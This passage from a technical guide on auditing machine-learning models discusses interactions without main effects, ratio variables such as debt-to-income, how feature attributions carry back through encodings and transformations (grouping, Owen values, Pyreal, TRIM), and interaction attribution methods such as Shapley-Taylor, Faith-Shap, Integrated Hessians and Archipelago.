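An unrestricted search produces false findings. In the first row, the lasso selected ten terms on average, of which seven were false, and Wang and colleagues' method selected about five. The strong-heredity search selected 2.8 and so made few false findings. The real products had coefficients of 2, twice those of the main effects, so we can't tell from these simulations how well an unrestricted search finds weak interactions.

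A more flexible search can find some of the interactions that a two-stage search misses, without examining every pair. In Hao and Zhang's simulation with 1,000 inputs and 200 cases, a two-stage search identified exactly the right interactions in 48% of runs. A version that added a product to the candidates as soon as both of its inputs had entered the model did so in 90% of runs. It still can't find exclusive-or, because neither input predicts the output on its own, so neither enters the model.

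A final model can obey heredity without providing evidence that either input to an interaction has an effect of its own. Chen, Li and Wang's method is an example. They centre the inputs, select terms without restriction, and convert the result back to the original units. The conversion introduces main effects automatically, by the algebra in the previous table. If the data already have a mean of zero, they suggest a small artificial shift to produce the same result.

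### Ratios without their parts

A ratio is also a product, since debt/income = debt × (1/income). A model that contains only the ratio therefore has an interaction without main effects. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, warned that such models can lead to incorrect inferences and recommended avoiding ratios in regression.

In a hypothetical group of borrowers, each has an income of 20,000 or 40,000 and a debt of 10,000 or 20,000, and all four combinations are equally common. The default rate is 10% at the lower income and 4% at the higher one, whatever the debt.

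| Debt-to-income ratio | Borrowers with this ratio | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Income 40,000, debt 10,000 | 4% |
| 0.5 | Income 20,000, debt 10,000, and income 40,000, debt 20,000 | 7% |
| 1 | Income 20,000, debt 20,000 | 10% |

Default rises steadily with the debt-to-income ratio, but only because the ratio contains income. Debt is irrelevant, though an analyst could easily conclude from the association that borrowers should reduce their debts. The association disappears within each income group. It would also disappear if every borrower had the same income, which fits a simulation finding in *Divided We Fall* that a ratio's estimated relationships change with the spread of its denominator.

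Sharing a denominator can also make ratios correlated with each other. According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that x/z and y/z have a correlation of around 0.5 if x, y and z are unrelated and equally variable relative to their averages. Debt-to-income and rent-to-income would then be correlated even if debts, rents and incomes were unrelated. *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* notes that this happens only when the denominator varies, so dividing everybody's hours of exercise by 24 doesn't create a correlation.

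Including a ratio without its parts also fixes in advance how the parts interact. Mooldijk, Labrecque and colleagues (2024), in *Ratios in regression analyses with causal questions*, studied blood pressure in 5,922 people using body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. With the index alone, each extra kilogram was associated with 0.22 mm Hg higher blood pressure at a height of 1.57 metres and 0.16 at 1.82 metres. This difference isn't evidence of an interaction, because a positive coefficient for weight/height² always implies a smaller effect of weight in taller people. When they added weight and 1/height² as separate terms, the figures reversed, to 0.16 and 0.22, though the evidence for this is weak because the interaction's confidence interval includes zero.

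Morris and colleagues defend some ratios with the example of heart rate. If one nurse counts beats for 15 seconds and another for 60, beats per minute is much more informative about the patient than the count or the duration alone. They add that no quantity is inherently a ratio, since a speedometer shows speed without recording distance or time. This is a good argument against automatically adding a ratio's components to a model, but it doesn't justify leaving them out for debt-to-income, because income plausibly affects default on its own. When an auditor has enough data, the simplest approach is to add debt and 1/income and test whether the ratio still contributes anything.

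### What carries over to a trained network

A trained network has no coefficient for x2 that changes when somebody moves the zero point. An attribution method does need a baseline, however, and the baseline has the same effect. With a baseline of a for x2 and b for x3, the four terms of the expansion have a direct meaning. The output with both inputs hidden is a·b, revealing x2 alone adds b·u2, revealing x3 alone adds a·u3, and the interaction adds u2·u3. For x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.5, this gives

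| Baseline of both inputs | Both hidden | Added by x2 alone | Added by x3 alone | Added by the interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.8 | −1.5 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Converting the inputs to other units makes no difference if the auditor also converts the baseline, but choosing a different baseline changes both the separate effects and the size of the interaction for this prediction. The cross-derivative ∂²f/∂x2∂x3, the rate at which the slope of f with respect to x2 changes with x3, corresponds to the product's coefficient. It is 1 everywhere in this example and needs no baseline. Wang and colleagues define interactions through its average, but positive and negative values can cancel. For x2²·x3, the cross-derivative is 2·x2, which averages zero over the range from −1 to 1.

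The intersection property becomes simpler because an auditor can feed a network any combination of values. If changing x1 alone never changes the output, and changing x2 alone never does either, then changing both can't, since the auditor can make the changes one at a time. In Peters's example, the combination reached after the first change never occurs in the data, so an auditor who allows only realistic combinations loses this guarantee.

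Under the marginality principle, a simple model that an auditor fits to imitate the network should include the separate terms for any product it contains. The principle doesn't apply to the network itself, but the lesson about heredity does apply to an auditor who examines only interactions among the highest-ranked inputs. If the ranking uses slopes or main effects, it will leave out x2 and x3 in the running example and both inputs of an exclusive-or. Ranking by the average squared derivative keeps them. The census data's 106 columns form only 5,565 pairs, so checking all of them may be feasible anyway.

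Kronmal's warning applies differently to an audit of the model. Suppose a network receives the debt-to-income ratio but not income, and learns the default rates in the ratio table. If a borrower who earns 20,000 cuts a debt from 20,000 to 10,000, the predicted risk falls from 10% to 7%, but the real risk stays at 10%. An audit would be correct to report that the network relies on debt, but the analyst would be wrong to conclude that debt causes defaults. A bank using the network would lend on better terms to people who are no safer.

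## Carrying attributions from transformed features back to the original input

A network may receive a loan applicant's age as several columns, such as age squared or a set of bins, but an analyst usually wants one score for age. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026), for example, summarises importance per clinical variable because one-hot coding had split each categorical variable into several columns. Auditors can compute such a score in several ways, and the results can differ a lot.

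### One-to-one transformations

If a developer replaces income with its logarithm and adjusts the model so that every prediction stays the same, the Shapley value of income also stays the same. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) showed this for shares of a model's variance, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022) showed it for single predictions. Anyone who knows the logarithm of an income also knows the income, so revealing either one changes the expected output by the same amount, and Shapley values depend only on these changes. The average squared derivative, by contrast, changes even when an input is only converted to different units.

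With a fixed baseline, the auditor has to transform the baseline as well. Suppose half the applicants earn 10,000 and half earn 40,000. Their average income is 25,000, but the average of the logarithms of their incomes corresponds to an income of 20,000. If the model's output rises with income, an applicant who earns 22,000 gets a negative score when the auditor replaces income with its mean, and a positive score when the auditor replaces the logarithm with its mean. Baselines drawn from the data avoid this problem because each row contains a real income and its own logarithm.

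The invariance result requires a transformation that loses no information. Squaring a number loses its sign, and binning an age loses its exact value, so a model that uses exact ages generally can't be rewritten as a function of bins. Giving such a model rounded ages, as Patel did, changes its input.

Attributions are easier to carry back if the network has used bins from the start. If age reaches it only through one binned column, the interventional score for age equals the score for that column. The observational scores can still differ, because exact age predicts features such as years of work experience better than a bin does.

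Retraining also breaks the invariance. Amoukou and colleagues point out that training on a transformed column generally produces a different model, even if the transformation is one-to-one. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) show how large the difference can be. They simulated outcomes that depended on 12 categorical inputs and trained networks on four encodings of the same categories. The table gives the share of the variance in new data that the networks explained, averaged over 200 repetitions.

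| Encoding | 4 categories per input | 12 categories per input |
|---|---|---|
| One number per category | 57% | 37% |
| One-hot | 60% | 48% |
| One-hot with one column left out | 55% | 37% |
| Binary digits | 56% | 42% |

All four encodings contain the same information. If two of these networks give an input different scores, the networks may really use it differently.

### Adding, grouping and explaining the pipeline

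Suppose one original input, x, supplies two columns, t1 and t2, and another input supplies a third column, u. The network computes t1·t2·u. Each column has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, so the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the auditor has revealed all three.

The simplest procedure is to compute a Shapley value for each column and add up the values for t1 and t2. Each column comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3, and x gets 2/3.

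Another procedure treats t1 and t2 as a single player, which the auditor reveals all at once. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives the general formula, which is the ordinary Shapley value with groups in place of columns:

φ(G) = (1/m!) × Σ over all orders of the m groups of [ v(S ∪ G) − v(S) ]

where S contains every column in the groups revealed before G. With only two players, x and u each come last in one of two orders, so each gets 1/2.

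The auditor can also explain the whole pipeline, g(T(x)), where T is the developer's transformation and g is the network. The auditor reveals or masks values in the original record and recomputes all the columns each time. This again attributes 1/2 to each of x and u.

Adding the columns' scores gives x more credit just because the developer split it into two columns. If x supplied ten columns and the network multiplied all ten together with u, x would get 10/11 of the credit and u would get 1/11. Amoukou and colleagues stress that adding also distorts the scores of the other inputs. Adding and grouping always agree if each interaction between different inputs involves at most one column from each input. Otherwise they can differ.

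Under observational scoring, adding attributions can also give x too little. Suppose x and u are independent, each is −1 or 1, and the network's output is their product. The developer supplies x twice. At x = u = 1, grouping the two copies gives x and u 1/2 each. When the copies are scored separately, revealing either one also reveals the other, so the output is known once u and one copy are revealed. In four of the six orders, u comes after at least one copy of x, so u gets 2/3 and the two copies get 1/3 between them.

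Owen and Prieur prove a related result, that two inputs get equal scores if each determines the other. In their example, the function is 1,000,000·x1 + x2, where x1 is always a million times x2. They consider equal scores reasonable because either input alone determines the output. Equal scores make the observational method a poor guide to which column a network relies on, but this doesn't matter when the auditor groups two columns that come from the same original input.

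*groupShapley* (2021) finds no reason to prefer adding up the one-hot columns' attributions, which takes longer than treating each original input as a single player and gives a different answer. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of players. The census data has 4,096 subsets if the players are its 12 inputs, and about 8 × 10³¹ if they are the 106 one-hot columns.

When there are too many subsets to check, software has to sample them, which adds random error. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it twice to the same credit decision by the same network, and the two lists of top three inputs had none in common. The two runs also drew different sets of 100 baseline rows, so checking every subset would not have removed all of this variation.

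### Impossible inputs and the Owen value

Masking columns separately can also give the network impossible inputs. Suppose an auditor compares a 30-year-old with a baseline aged 50, using the earlier age columns A ("under 40") and B ("40 or over"). If the auditor reveals A but not B, A takes the 30-year-old's value and B keeps the baseline's, so both are 1. No training example has both columns set to 1, so the network's output could be almost arbitrary.

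For example, suppose the network contains the term 0.6·A·B·u, where u is 1 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline. This term is zero for every real person, because either A or B is always zero. But separate Shapley values give A a score of 0.1, B −0.2 and u 0.1. When the scores for A and B are added, age seems to lower the output by 0.1, and u seems to raise it by the same amount. Grouping A and B correctly gives both age and u a score of zero.

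Observational scoring avoids these inputs because it fills in hidden columns with values compatible with the revealed ones, but adding up the column scores can still give a wrong score for the original input. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on a simulated model with one categorical and three numerical inputs. In one example, the category's summed score changed sign when they switched from one-hot coding to an encoding that leaves one column out. They also found large errors for most of 1,000 new cases, especially with one column left out.

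The Owen value (named after Guillermo Owen, not the Owen of Owen and Prieur) corrects the sum of each input's column scores while still giving each column its own score. It averages only over orders in which columns from the same input are next to each other. For t1·t2·u, this rules out the two orders with u in the middle. In the remaining four, u comes last twice, and t1 and t2 come last once each.

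| Procedure | t1 | t2 | Total for x | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Grouping t1 and t2 | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Explaining the pipeline | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Adding Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues call adding the ordinary Shapley values of one-hot columns "a common misconception". They prove that adding the columns' Owen values instead gives the original input's interventional Shapley value.

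The Owen values of individual columns can still depend on impossible inputs. In the example with the two age columns, A gets 0.15 and B gets −0.15. The total of zero is correct, but an analyst who saw the separate scores would think that being under 40 mattered. An auditor who averages absolute scores over many people should therefore add up each person's column scores before taking absolute values, because adding the absolute values of 0.15 and −0.15 gives 0.3 instead of zero.

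Grouping also has a weakness. When the baseline consists of column averages, it can give a nonzero score to an input that never affects the output. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the columns are t1 = x and t2 = x², and the network computes t2 − t1². The output is zero for every x. But the column averages are 1/2 and 1/3, a combination that no value of x produces, and the output at that baseline is 1/12. Grouping therefore gives x a score of −1/12, while the pipeline procedure gives it zero. Filom and colleagues' proof that grouping is exact for one-hot columns relies on baselines drawn from the data, where all the columns of an input come from the same row.

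Explaining the pipeline is also the only one of these procedures that can separate inputs combined in one column. For example, the earlier network receives the debt-to-income ratio but not income. Suppose a borrower has 20,000 in debt and 20,000 in income, while the baseline is 10,000 in debt and 40,000 in income. Revealing either input first raises the risk from 4% to 7%, and revealing the other then raises it to 10%, so debt and income get three percentage points each.

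An auditor with access to the original records and the developer's code should normally explain the pipeline. The main technical drawback is that derivative-based methods don't work across bins or category codes. The procedure can still create impossible combinations of different inputs.

### Reversing transformations with Pyreal

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts finished scores into a form for display. It reverses a transformation's effect on the scores using a rule specific to that transformation. Scores for scaled inputs stay the same, a binned input takes the score of its bin, and an input that the model never received gets zero. Pyreal adds the scores of one-hot columns, which has the problems described above. Some transformations have no such rule. For instance, if a developer has combined several inputs into one column, the software may have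 to stop there and display the combined column.

Pyreal also offers a better way to handle categories, the pipeline procedure. The explanation method can work on the category itself, and Pyreal converts the category to one-hot columns only when the model needs them, so it never produces a row with two categories or none.

To find out whether such conversions help, Zytek and colleagues showed 94 people explanations of predictions about house prices and students' exam results. Some explanations used the model's columns, and others used Pyreal's version, with ordinary units and place names. Participants rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5.

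| Participants | Model's columns | Pyreal's version |
|---|---|---|
| No property experience, little data experience | 2.40 | 3.06 |
| No property experience, more data experience | 3.01 | 2.73 |
| Worked in property (house prices only) | 2.72 | 2.88 |

People with little data experience clearly preferred the converted version. One of them asked "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" about a standardised column. More experienced participants preferred the model's columns, which fits the earlier observation that developers often prefer them. But rating an explanation as useful doesn't show that somebody has understood it correctly, and the differences among property workers were small.

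### Scoring meaningful features of raw signals

For images and sound, the problem runs in the opposite direction. The network receives thousands of pixels or readings, none of which means much alone, and the analyst thinks in terms of frequencies or shapes. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, describe a method for this called TRIM, short for "transformation importance". If T converts a signal x into meaningful features s, and T⁻¹ converts them back, the auditor explains the function

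f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s)).

To score a frequency, for example, the auditor changes it, rebuilds the signal and feeds the result to the original network, which needs no retraining. If rebuilding alone alters the signal slightly, the auditor adds the difference back.

Singh and colleagues tested TRIM on 500 simulated datasets in which the outcome depended on one frequency. They combined it with contextual decomposition, an attribution method from their own group that tracks the chosen features' contribution through each layer. This combination ranked a wrong frequency first in 0.4% of cases. With three other attribution methods, including SHAP, the error rate was between 3.6% and 4.2%. They also applied TRIM to a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. The network relied most on details at about the scale of galaxy clusters, which physicists already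 knew to be sensitive to this density.

When a transformation mixes inputs, Shapley values are no longer invariant, so a feature's TRIM score depends on which other features are chosen with it. For example, the sum s = x1 + x2 can get two different scores for the function f = x1 at x1 = x2 = 1, with baselines of zero. If the other feature is the difference d = x1 − x2, then f = (s + d)/2, and s gets a score of 1. If the other feature is x2, then f = s − x2, and s gets a score of 2, even though the model, the prediction and the meaning of s are the same.

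*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) uses a similar method, a "domain mapping", to study networks that detect damaged ball bearings from vibrations. Engineers look for damage in the envelope spectrum, which shows how often the strength of the vibration rises and falls. A crack in the outer ring produces a peak at the rate at which the balls pass over it. The mapping divides each quarter-second recording into this spectrum and a residual, which together reproduce the recording exactly. Decker and colleagues hold the residual fixed and score only the spectrum.

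Three networks were trained on artificially damaged bearings, then tested on real damage. The convolutional network found 96% of the faults, the recurrent network 81% and the fully connected network 64%. The networks ranked in the same order by the share of attribution that fell on the frequencies engineers check. This suggests that such scores could help predict which model will generalise, but three networks would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

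Both TRIM and domain mappings need a way to rebuild the signal, which many useful features don't allow. For example, an image can't be rebuilt from the statement that it shows a large object. In *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations*, Malach, Meiseles and colleagues (2025) propose Latent SHAP, a method that doesn't require a fully invertible transformation. They checked its accuracy on two controlled datasets and demonstrated it on images, text and cybersecurity data.

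### How much encoding and scaling matter in practice

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* uses data on 46,144 people in Virginia and a boosted-tree model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. When age was the most important input for a person, binning age often lowered its rank by three to five places. The 20-place shift mentioned earlier is less alarming than it sounds, because the dataset has only eight inputs. A shift that large is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately, and many of those columns probably have scores close to zero.

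These experiments retrained the model for every set of bins, so part of the change may reflect a real difference in how much the model used age. A model that receives only coarse ages can get less information from age, and age's importance rose as the number of bins increased. In another example, only the ages given to the model for the explanation changed, and the model stayed the same. Dividing age into 12 intervals lowered age's score for one person from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. The score of 0.37 describes the model's response to a typical age in that interval, not to the person's real age.

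Koenen and Wright's simulations suggest that many apparent disagreements between attribution methods come from baselines. Besides the four encodings, they tried three ways of scaling numerical inputs, and measured how closely each method's scores followed the true effects. When they shifted every input to a mean of zero, most methods agreed well. Without this shift, methods with a built-in baseline of zero did worse, especially for non-linear effects, because zero was no longer a typical value. Setting the baseline to the mean restored performance for methods with an adjustable baseline.

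They measured agreement by correlation, which ignores constant differences between scores. Suppose a model adds an input with a mean of 2 to its output. The input's average score is 2 with a baseline of zero and 0 with a baseline at the mean, but the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. Two methods can therefore agree by this measure and still rank a person's inputs differently.

Plain derivatives measured an input's contribution to individual predictions poorly. In a separate test, however, they separated relevant from irrelevant inputs almost perfectly when effects were linear or categorical. Koenen and Wright added up the encoded columns' scores, which was fairly safe because their simulated outcomes contained no interactions. The simulated inputs were also uncorrelated, so the results don't show how well the methods would agree on most real data.

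The choice of encoding can, intentionally or not, make a protected attribute such as age or race look less important than it is. An auditor who receives only the processed table and the model cannot rule this out. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* recommends that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. The auditor should ask for the original records and the code that transforms them, and compute the attribution for age as it was recorded.

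## Attribution methods that score interactions

A model that multiplies two inputs can have the same Shapley values as one that adds them. At x2 = x3 = 1, with baselines of 0, each input has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both x2·x3 and 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3. But setting x2 back to 0 lowers the first model's output by 1 and the second model's by only 0.5. Interaction attribution methods distinguish the two models by scoring pairs or larger groups of inputs as well as single inputs.

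### The second difference and the Shapley interaction index

Most of these methods use the difference D from the definition of an interaction, with hiding and revealing as the two levels of each input. Let T be a set of other inputs that the auditor has already revealed. The second difference for inputs i and j is then

δij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T),

where v(S) is again the model's output with only the inputs in S revealed. For x2·x3 it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the additive model it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

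With more than two inputs, the second difference can depend on T. For the product a·b·c, with all three inputs going from 0 to 1, the second difference for a and b is 0 while c is hidden and 1 once c is revealed. To get a single score for the pair, a method has to average over the possible sets T, and the methods below differ mainly in how they weight those sets.

The oldest is the Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it as a random process. Fuse i and j into one artificial player, put all the players in random order, and compute the second difference for the inputs that come before the fused pair. With n inputs in total and t inputs in T, the average is

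I(i, j) = Σ over all T of [ t!·(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · δij(T).

For a·b·c, the third input comes before the fused pair in half of the orders, so each pair gets 1/2.

This index satisfies three axioms that carry over from the Shapley value. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two models to be the sums of their scores. Symmetry gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role, and the dummy axiom gives zero to every pair containing an input that never changes v. Many other indices satisfy these axioms, so Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom, which requires the score of a pair i, j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always revealed minus its Shapley value when j is always hidden.

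The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency, the property that all the scores add up to the change in output. For a·b·c, the scores of the three pairs alone total 3/2, although the output changes by only 1. For a product of ten inputs, the 45 pair scores total 5 for the same change in output.

The n-Shapley values restore efficiency. When the largest groups scored are pairs, n-Shapley values keep the pair scores and subtract half of each from the Shapley values of its two members. In a·b·c, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3 and belongs to two pairs that each score 1/2, so its new score is 1/3 − 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. The scores now add up to 1, but each input has a negative score even though no input ever lowers the model's output.

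### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid negative scores in this example with the Shapley-Taylor index. If pairs are the largest groups, the score of a single input is simply the effect of revealing it first, v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, they put all the inputs in random order and compute the second difference for the inputs that come before both i and j. The average over orders is

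(2/n) × Σ over all T of δij(T) / C(n − 1, t),

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t inputs from n − 1. For x2·x3 this gives the pair the whole effect of 1 and each input 0. In a·b·c, the third input comes before both of the others in a third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3 and each input 0.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of Shapley values, which are also the coefficients of a weighted regression that approximates v(S) by adding up the scores of the inputs in S. Faith-Shap adds pair scores to that regression. It minimises

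Σ over all S of μ(S) × [ v(S) − (sum of the scores of all inputs and pairs inside S) ]²,

and requires an exact fit when everything is hidden and when everything is revealed. The weights μ(S) are the ones that produce Shapley values when there are no pair scores.

For a·b·c, symmetry leaves only two unknowns, a score s for each input and a score p for each pair. The fit must be exact when all three inputs are revealed, so 3s + 3p = 1. The approximation gives s when one input is revealed and 2s + p when two are, but the true output is 0 in both cases. Because the weights are equal, the best fit minimises s² + (2s + p)², which gives s = −1/6 and p = 1/2.

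| Method, for a·b·c explained up to pairs | Each pair | Each input | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index with ordinary Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/2 |
| n-Shapley values | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree on linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. They differ because Shapley-Taylor adds an interaction distribution axiom, which forbids a pure interaction from giving credit to any smaller group below the maximum size. This forces the single scores to zero, and symmetry then divides the total of 1 equally among the three pairs. Faith-Shap requires the best fit instead. (With three inputs it always matches n-Shapley values, but for a product of four inputs it gives 0.3 per pair and −0.2 per input, against 1/3 and −1/4.)

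The negative scores are easy to misread. Suppose a bank's model raises a fraud alert only if a payment is large, foreign and made at night. "Foreign" never lowers the output, and on its own it has no effect. Its score of −1/6 only compensates for pair scores that are too large, but an auditor could take it to mean that a foreign payment is less suspicious when nothing else is unusual. An auditor could also take the Shapley-Taylor score of 1/3 for "large and foreign" to mean that these two conditions produce a third of an alert, when they produce none unless the payment is also made at night.

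| Inputs revealed | True output | Predicted by Shapley-Taylor scores | Predicted by Faith-Shap scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over the six incomplete subsets, Faith-Shap's squared errors add up to 1/6 and Shapley-Taylor's to 1/3. Neither fits well, because no set of pair scores can describe a three-way interaction. If the auditor also scores groups of three, both methods give 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

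Tsai and colleagues argue that Shapley-Taylor neglects most subsets when it scores single inputs. In their example, a task needs at least two of eleven workers. Each worker contributes 1, but each pair of workers loses 0.2 through friction. A team of five produces 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3, while all eleven produce 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Because a worker alone also produces 0, every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, even though teams of every size in between produce something. Faith-Shap describes the situation well, giving each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the actual contribution of 1 and loss of 0.2.

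Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority-vote example to criticise the Shapley interaction index, and the example also counts against Faith-Shap. If a model rejects a loan when at least two of three warning signs are present, the second difference for a pair is 1 with the third sign hidden and −1 with it revealed. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap weight these two values equally, so every pair gets zero. Faith-Shap then gives each sign 1/3, as if the signs simply added up. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each sign 0, which at least shows that no sign is enough alone.

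Only Shapley-Taylor's scores for single inputs can be read as what each input does on its own, starting from the baseline. Faith-Shap is better for predicting the output for other combinations of inputs. With either method, the auditor should report how far the predictions from the scores are from the model's real outputs, because a large gap is a sign of interactions among more inputs than the scores cover.

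### Integrated Hessians and leaking interactions

A different group of methods uses derivatives. Integrated Gradients, which scores single inputs, moves all the inputs in a straight line from their baselines b to their real values x and accumulates the slope for each input along the way:

IGi = (xi − bi) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi dt, evaluated at b + t·(x − b) for t from 0 to 1.

Integrated Hessians applies this procedure twice. The first pass gives each input a score, which is itself a function of all the inputs, and the second pass divides that score among the inputs again. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give the resulting formula for two different inputs,

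aij = (xi − bi)·(xj − bj) × ∫∫ s·t·∂²f/∂xi∂xj ds dt,

evaluated at b + s·t·(x − b), with s and t both running from 0 to 1.

For x2·x3 with baselines of zero, the first pass gives x2·x3/2 to each input. Each half is also a product, so the second pass splits it in half again. At x2 = x3 = 1, x2 and x3 each get 1/4 individually, and the pair gets the remaining 1/2. The method satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency, and each input's scores add up to its Integrated Gradients score. But it has no equivalent of the interaction distribution axiom, so it assigns part of a pure interaction to single inputs. An auditor would wrongly conclude that x2 has some effect when x3 is at its baseline.

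Integrated Hessians also needs second derivatives. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero and are therefore piecewise linear. The unit that computes a logical AND, max(0, a + b − 1), has a second difference of 1 but a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its kink, so the method gives the pair a score of zero. Butler and colleagues recovered the correct interactions from 500 simulated cases, but they used a Gaussian process, which is smooth.

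Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this misplaced credit "leakage". Their example is the function x1 + x1·x2². At x1 = x2 = 1 with baselines of zero, x1 alone contributes 1, x2 alone contributes 0, and their interaction contributes 1. Integrated Hessians gives 10/9 to x1 alone, 4/9 to x2 alone and 4/9 to the pair, so more than half of the interaction's contribution has leaked into the individual scores for x1 and x2.

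The leak occurs because the second pass varies both inputs together. Baniecki and colleagues instead keep input i revealed, treat its attribution score as the payoff of a new game, and compute the Shapley value of every other input j in that game. This value, called a meta-attribution, measures how much j adds to the score of i. The part of the score that remains when all other inputs are hidden is due to i alone.

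In the same example, the Shapley value of x1 is 1.5, which splits into meta-attributions of 1 for x1 alone and 0.5 from x2. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method, x1 scores 4/3, of which 1/3 comes from x2, and x2 scores 2/3, all of it from x1. Both versions correctly give x2 alone zero.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that when the underlying scores are Shapley values, the two directions of a meta-attribution add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. Meta-attributions therefore provide no new pair scores for an auditor who already uses Shapley values. They are more useful for extending methods based on gradients or attention, though they have the same faults as those methods. For example, when each score is an input multiplied by its gradient, the meta-attributions for x1 + x1·x2² total 4, although the output changes by only 2.

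The direction of an interaction score needs careful wording in a report because it isn't causal. With Integrated Gradients, x1 adds twice as much to x2's score as x2 adds to x1's, only because the model squares x2. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) similarly divides a pair's score according to how the interaction builds up as the inputs move from one set of values to another, instead of splitting it equally. On German credit data, this changed the ranking of inputs in 12.3% of cases. Whether the intermediate values should matter is debatable, especially for an input like "has a checking account", which has none.

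Baniecki and colleagues tested meta-attributions on networks that match text to images. They combined four labelled pictures into a grid and measured the share of the interaction scores that connected each word to the right picture. Random scores would get 0.25. The meta-attribution version of a gradient method reached 0.84 on one network, while two existing interaction methods reached 0.79 and 0.86, so the main advantage of meta-attributions is speed. For a language model, they give examples from a few prompts, which they describe as a qualitative showcase. For a prompt about a vegan recipe, single-word scores highlighted "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", while meta-attributions highlighted the pair "honey" and "butter".

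### Archipelago and human annotations

A pair of features can have a positive interaction score even when it lowers the output. Suppose a network rates the sentiment of a film review, and "bad" or "awful" alone lowers the rating by 0.8, while the two together lower it by 1. The second difference is −1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.6. It is positive because the second word lowers the rating by only another 0.2, but a reader who sees a positive score beside "bad, awful" will probably think it is an error.

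Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, therefore separate finding an interaction from scoring it. Their method, Archipelago, gives a group of interacting inputs the effect of revealing the whole group at once:

φ(group) = v(group) − v(∅).

Archipelago's score for "bad, awful" is −1. Tsang and colleagues justify the score with the Set Attribution axiom, which says that if a model is a sum of functions of separate groups of inputs, each group should get the value of its own function. For example, a group whose function is x2 + x3 + x2·x3 gets 3 at x2 = x3 = 1. Shapley-Taylor would give 1 to x2, 1 to x3 and 1 to the pair. Archipelago's score is easier to understand, but it doesn't show how much of the 3 is due to interaction.

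To find the groups, Archipelago computes the second difference of each pair twice, once with all other inputs revealed and once with all other inputs hidden, and averages the squares. It then merges overlapping pairs, so if a interacts with b and b with c, the three form one group. The number of model outputs it needs grows with the square of the number of inputs. For twenty inputs it needs about 420 outputs, while evaluating every subset would take more than a million.

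This shortcut misses interactions among more than three inputs that appear only when some of those inputs are revealed and others hidden. Tsang and colleagues consider such interactions unlikely, because a blank word carries no meaning. The assumption is weaker for a table of loan applicants, where the baseline may be an ordinary value such as the average age. Tsang and colleagues designed three simulated functions with 40 inputs around the two situations that Archipelago examines. On these functions, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while its competitors did little better than chance. On a fourth function, a sum of products, most competitors also ranked the pairs perfectly.

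They also compared the scores with human judgements. They trained BERT, a language network, to rate film reviews and correlated the attribution scores for phrases with people's ratings of the same phrases on a five-point scale. In a second test, they used images and measured how well the scores identified the segments people labelled with the object the network recognised. Both tests used only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores.

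| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings | Agreement with image labels (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Sampling Occlusion (text only) | 0.794 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
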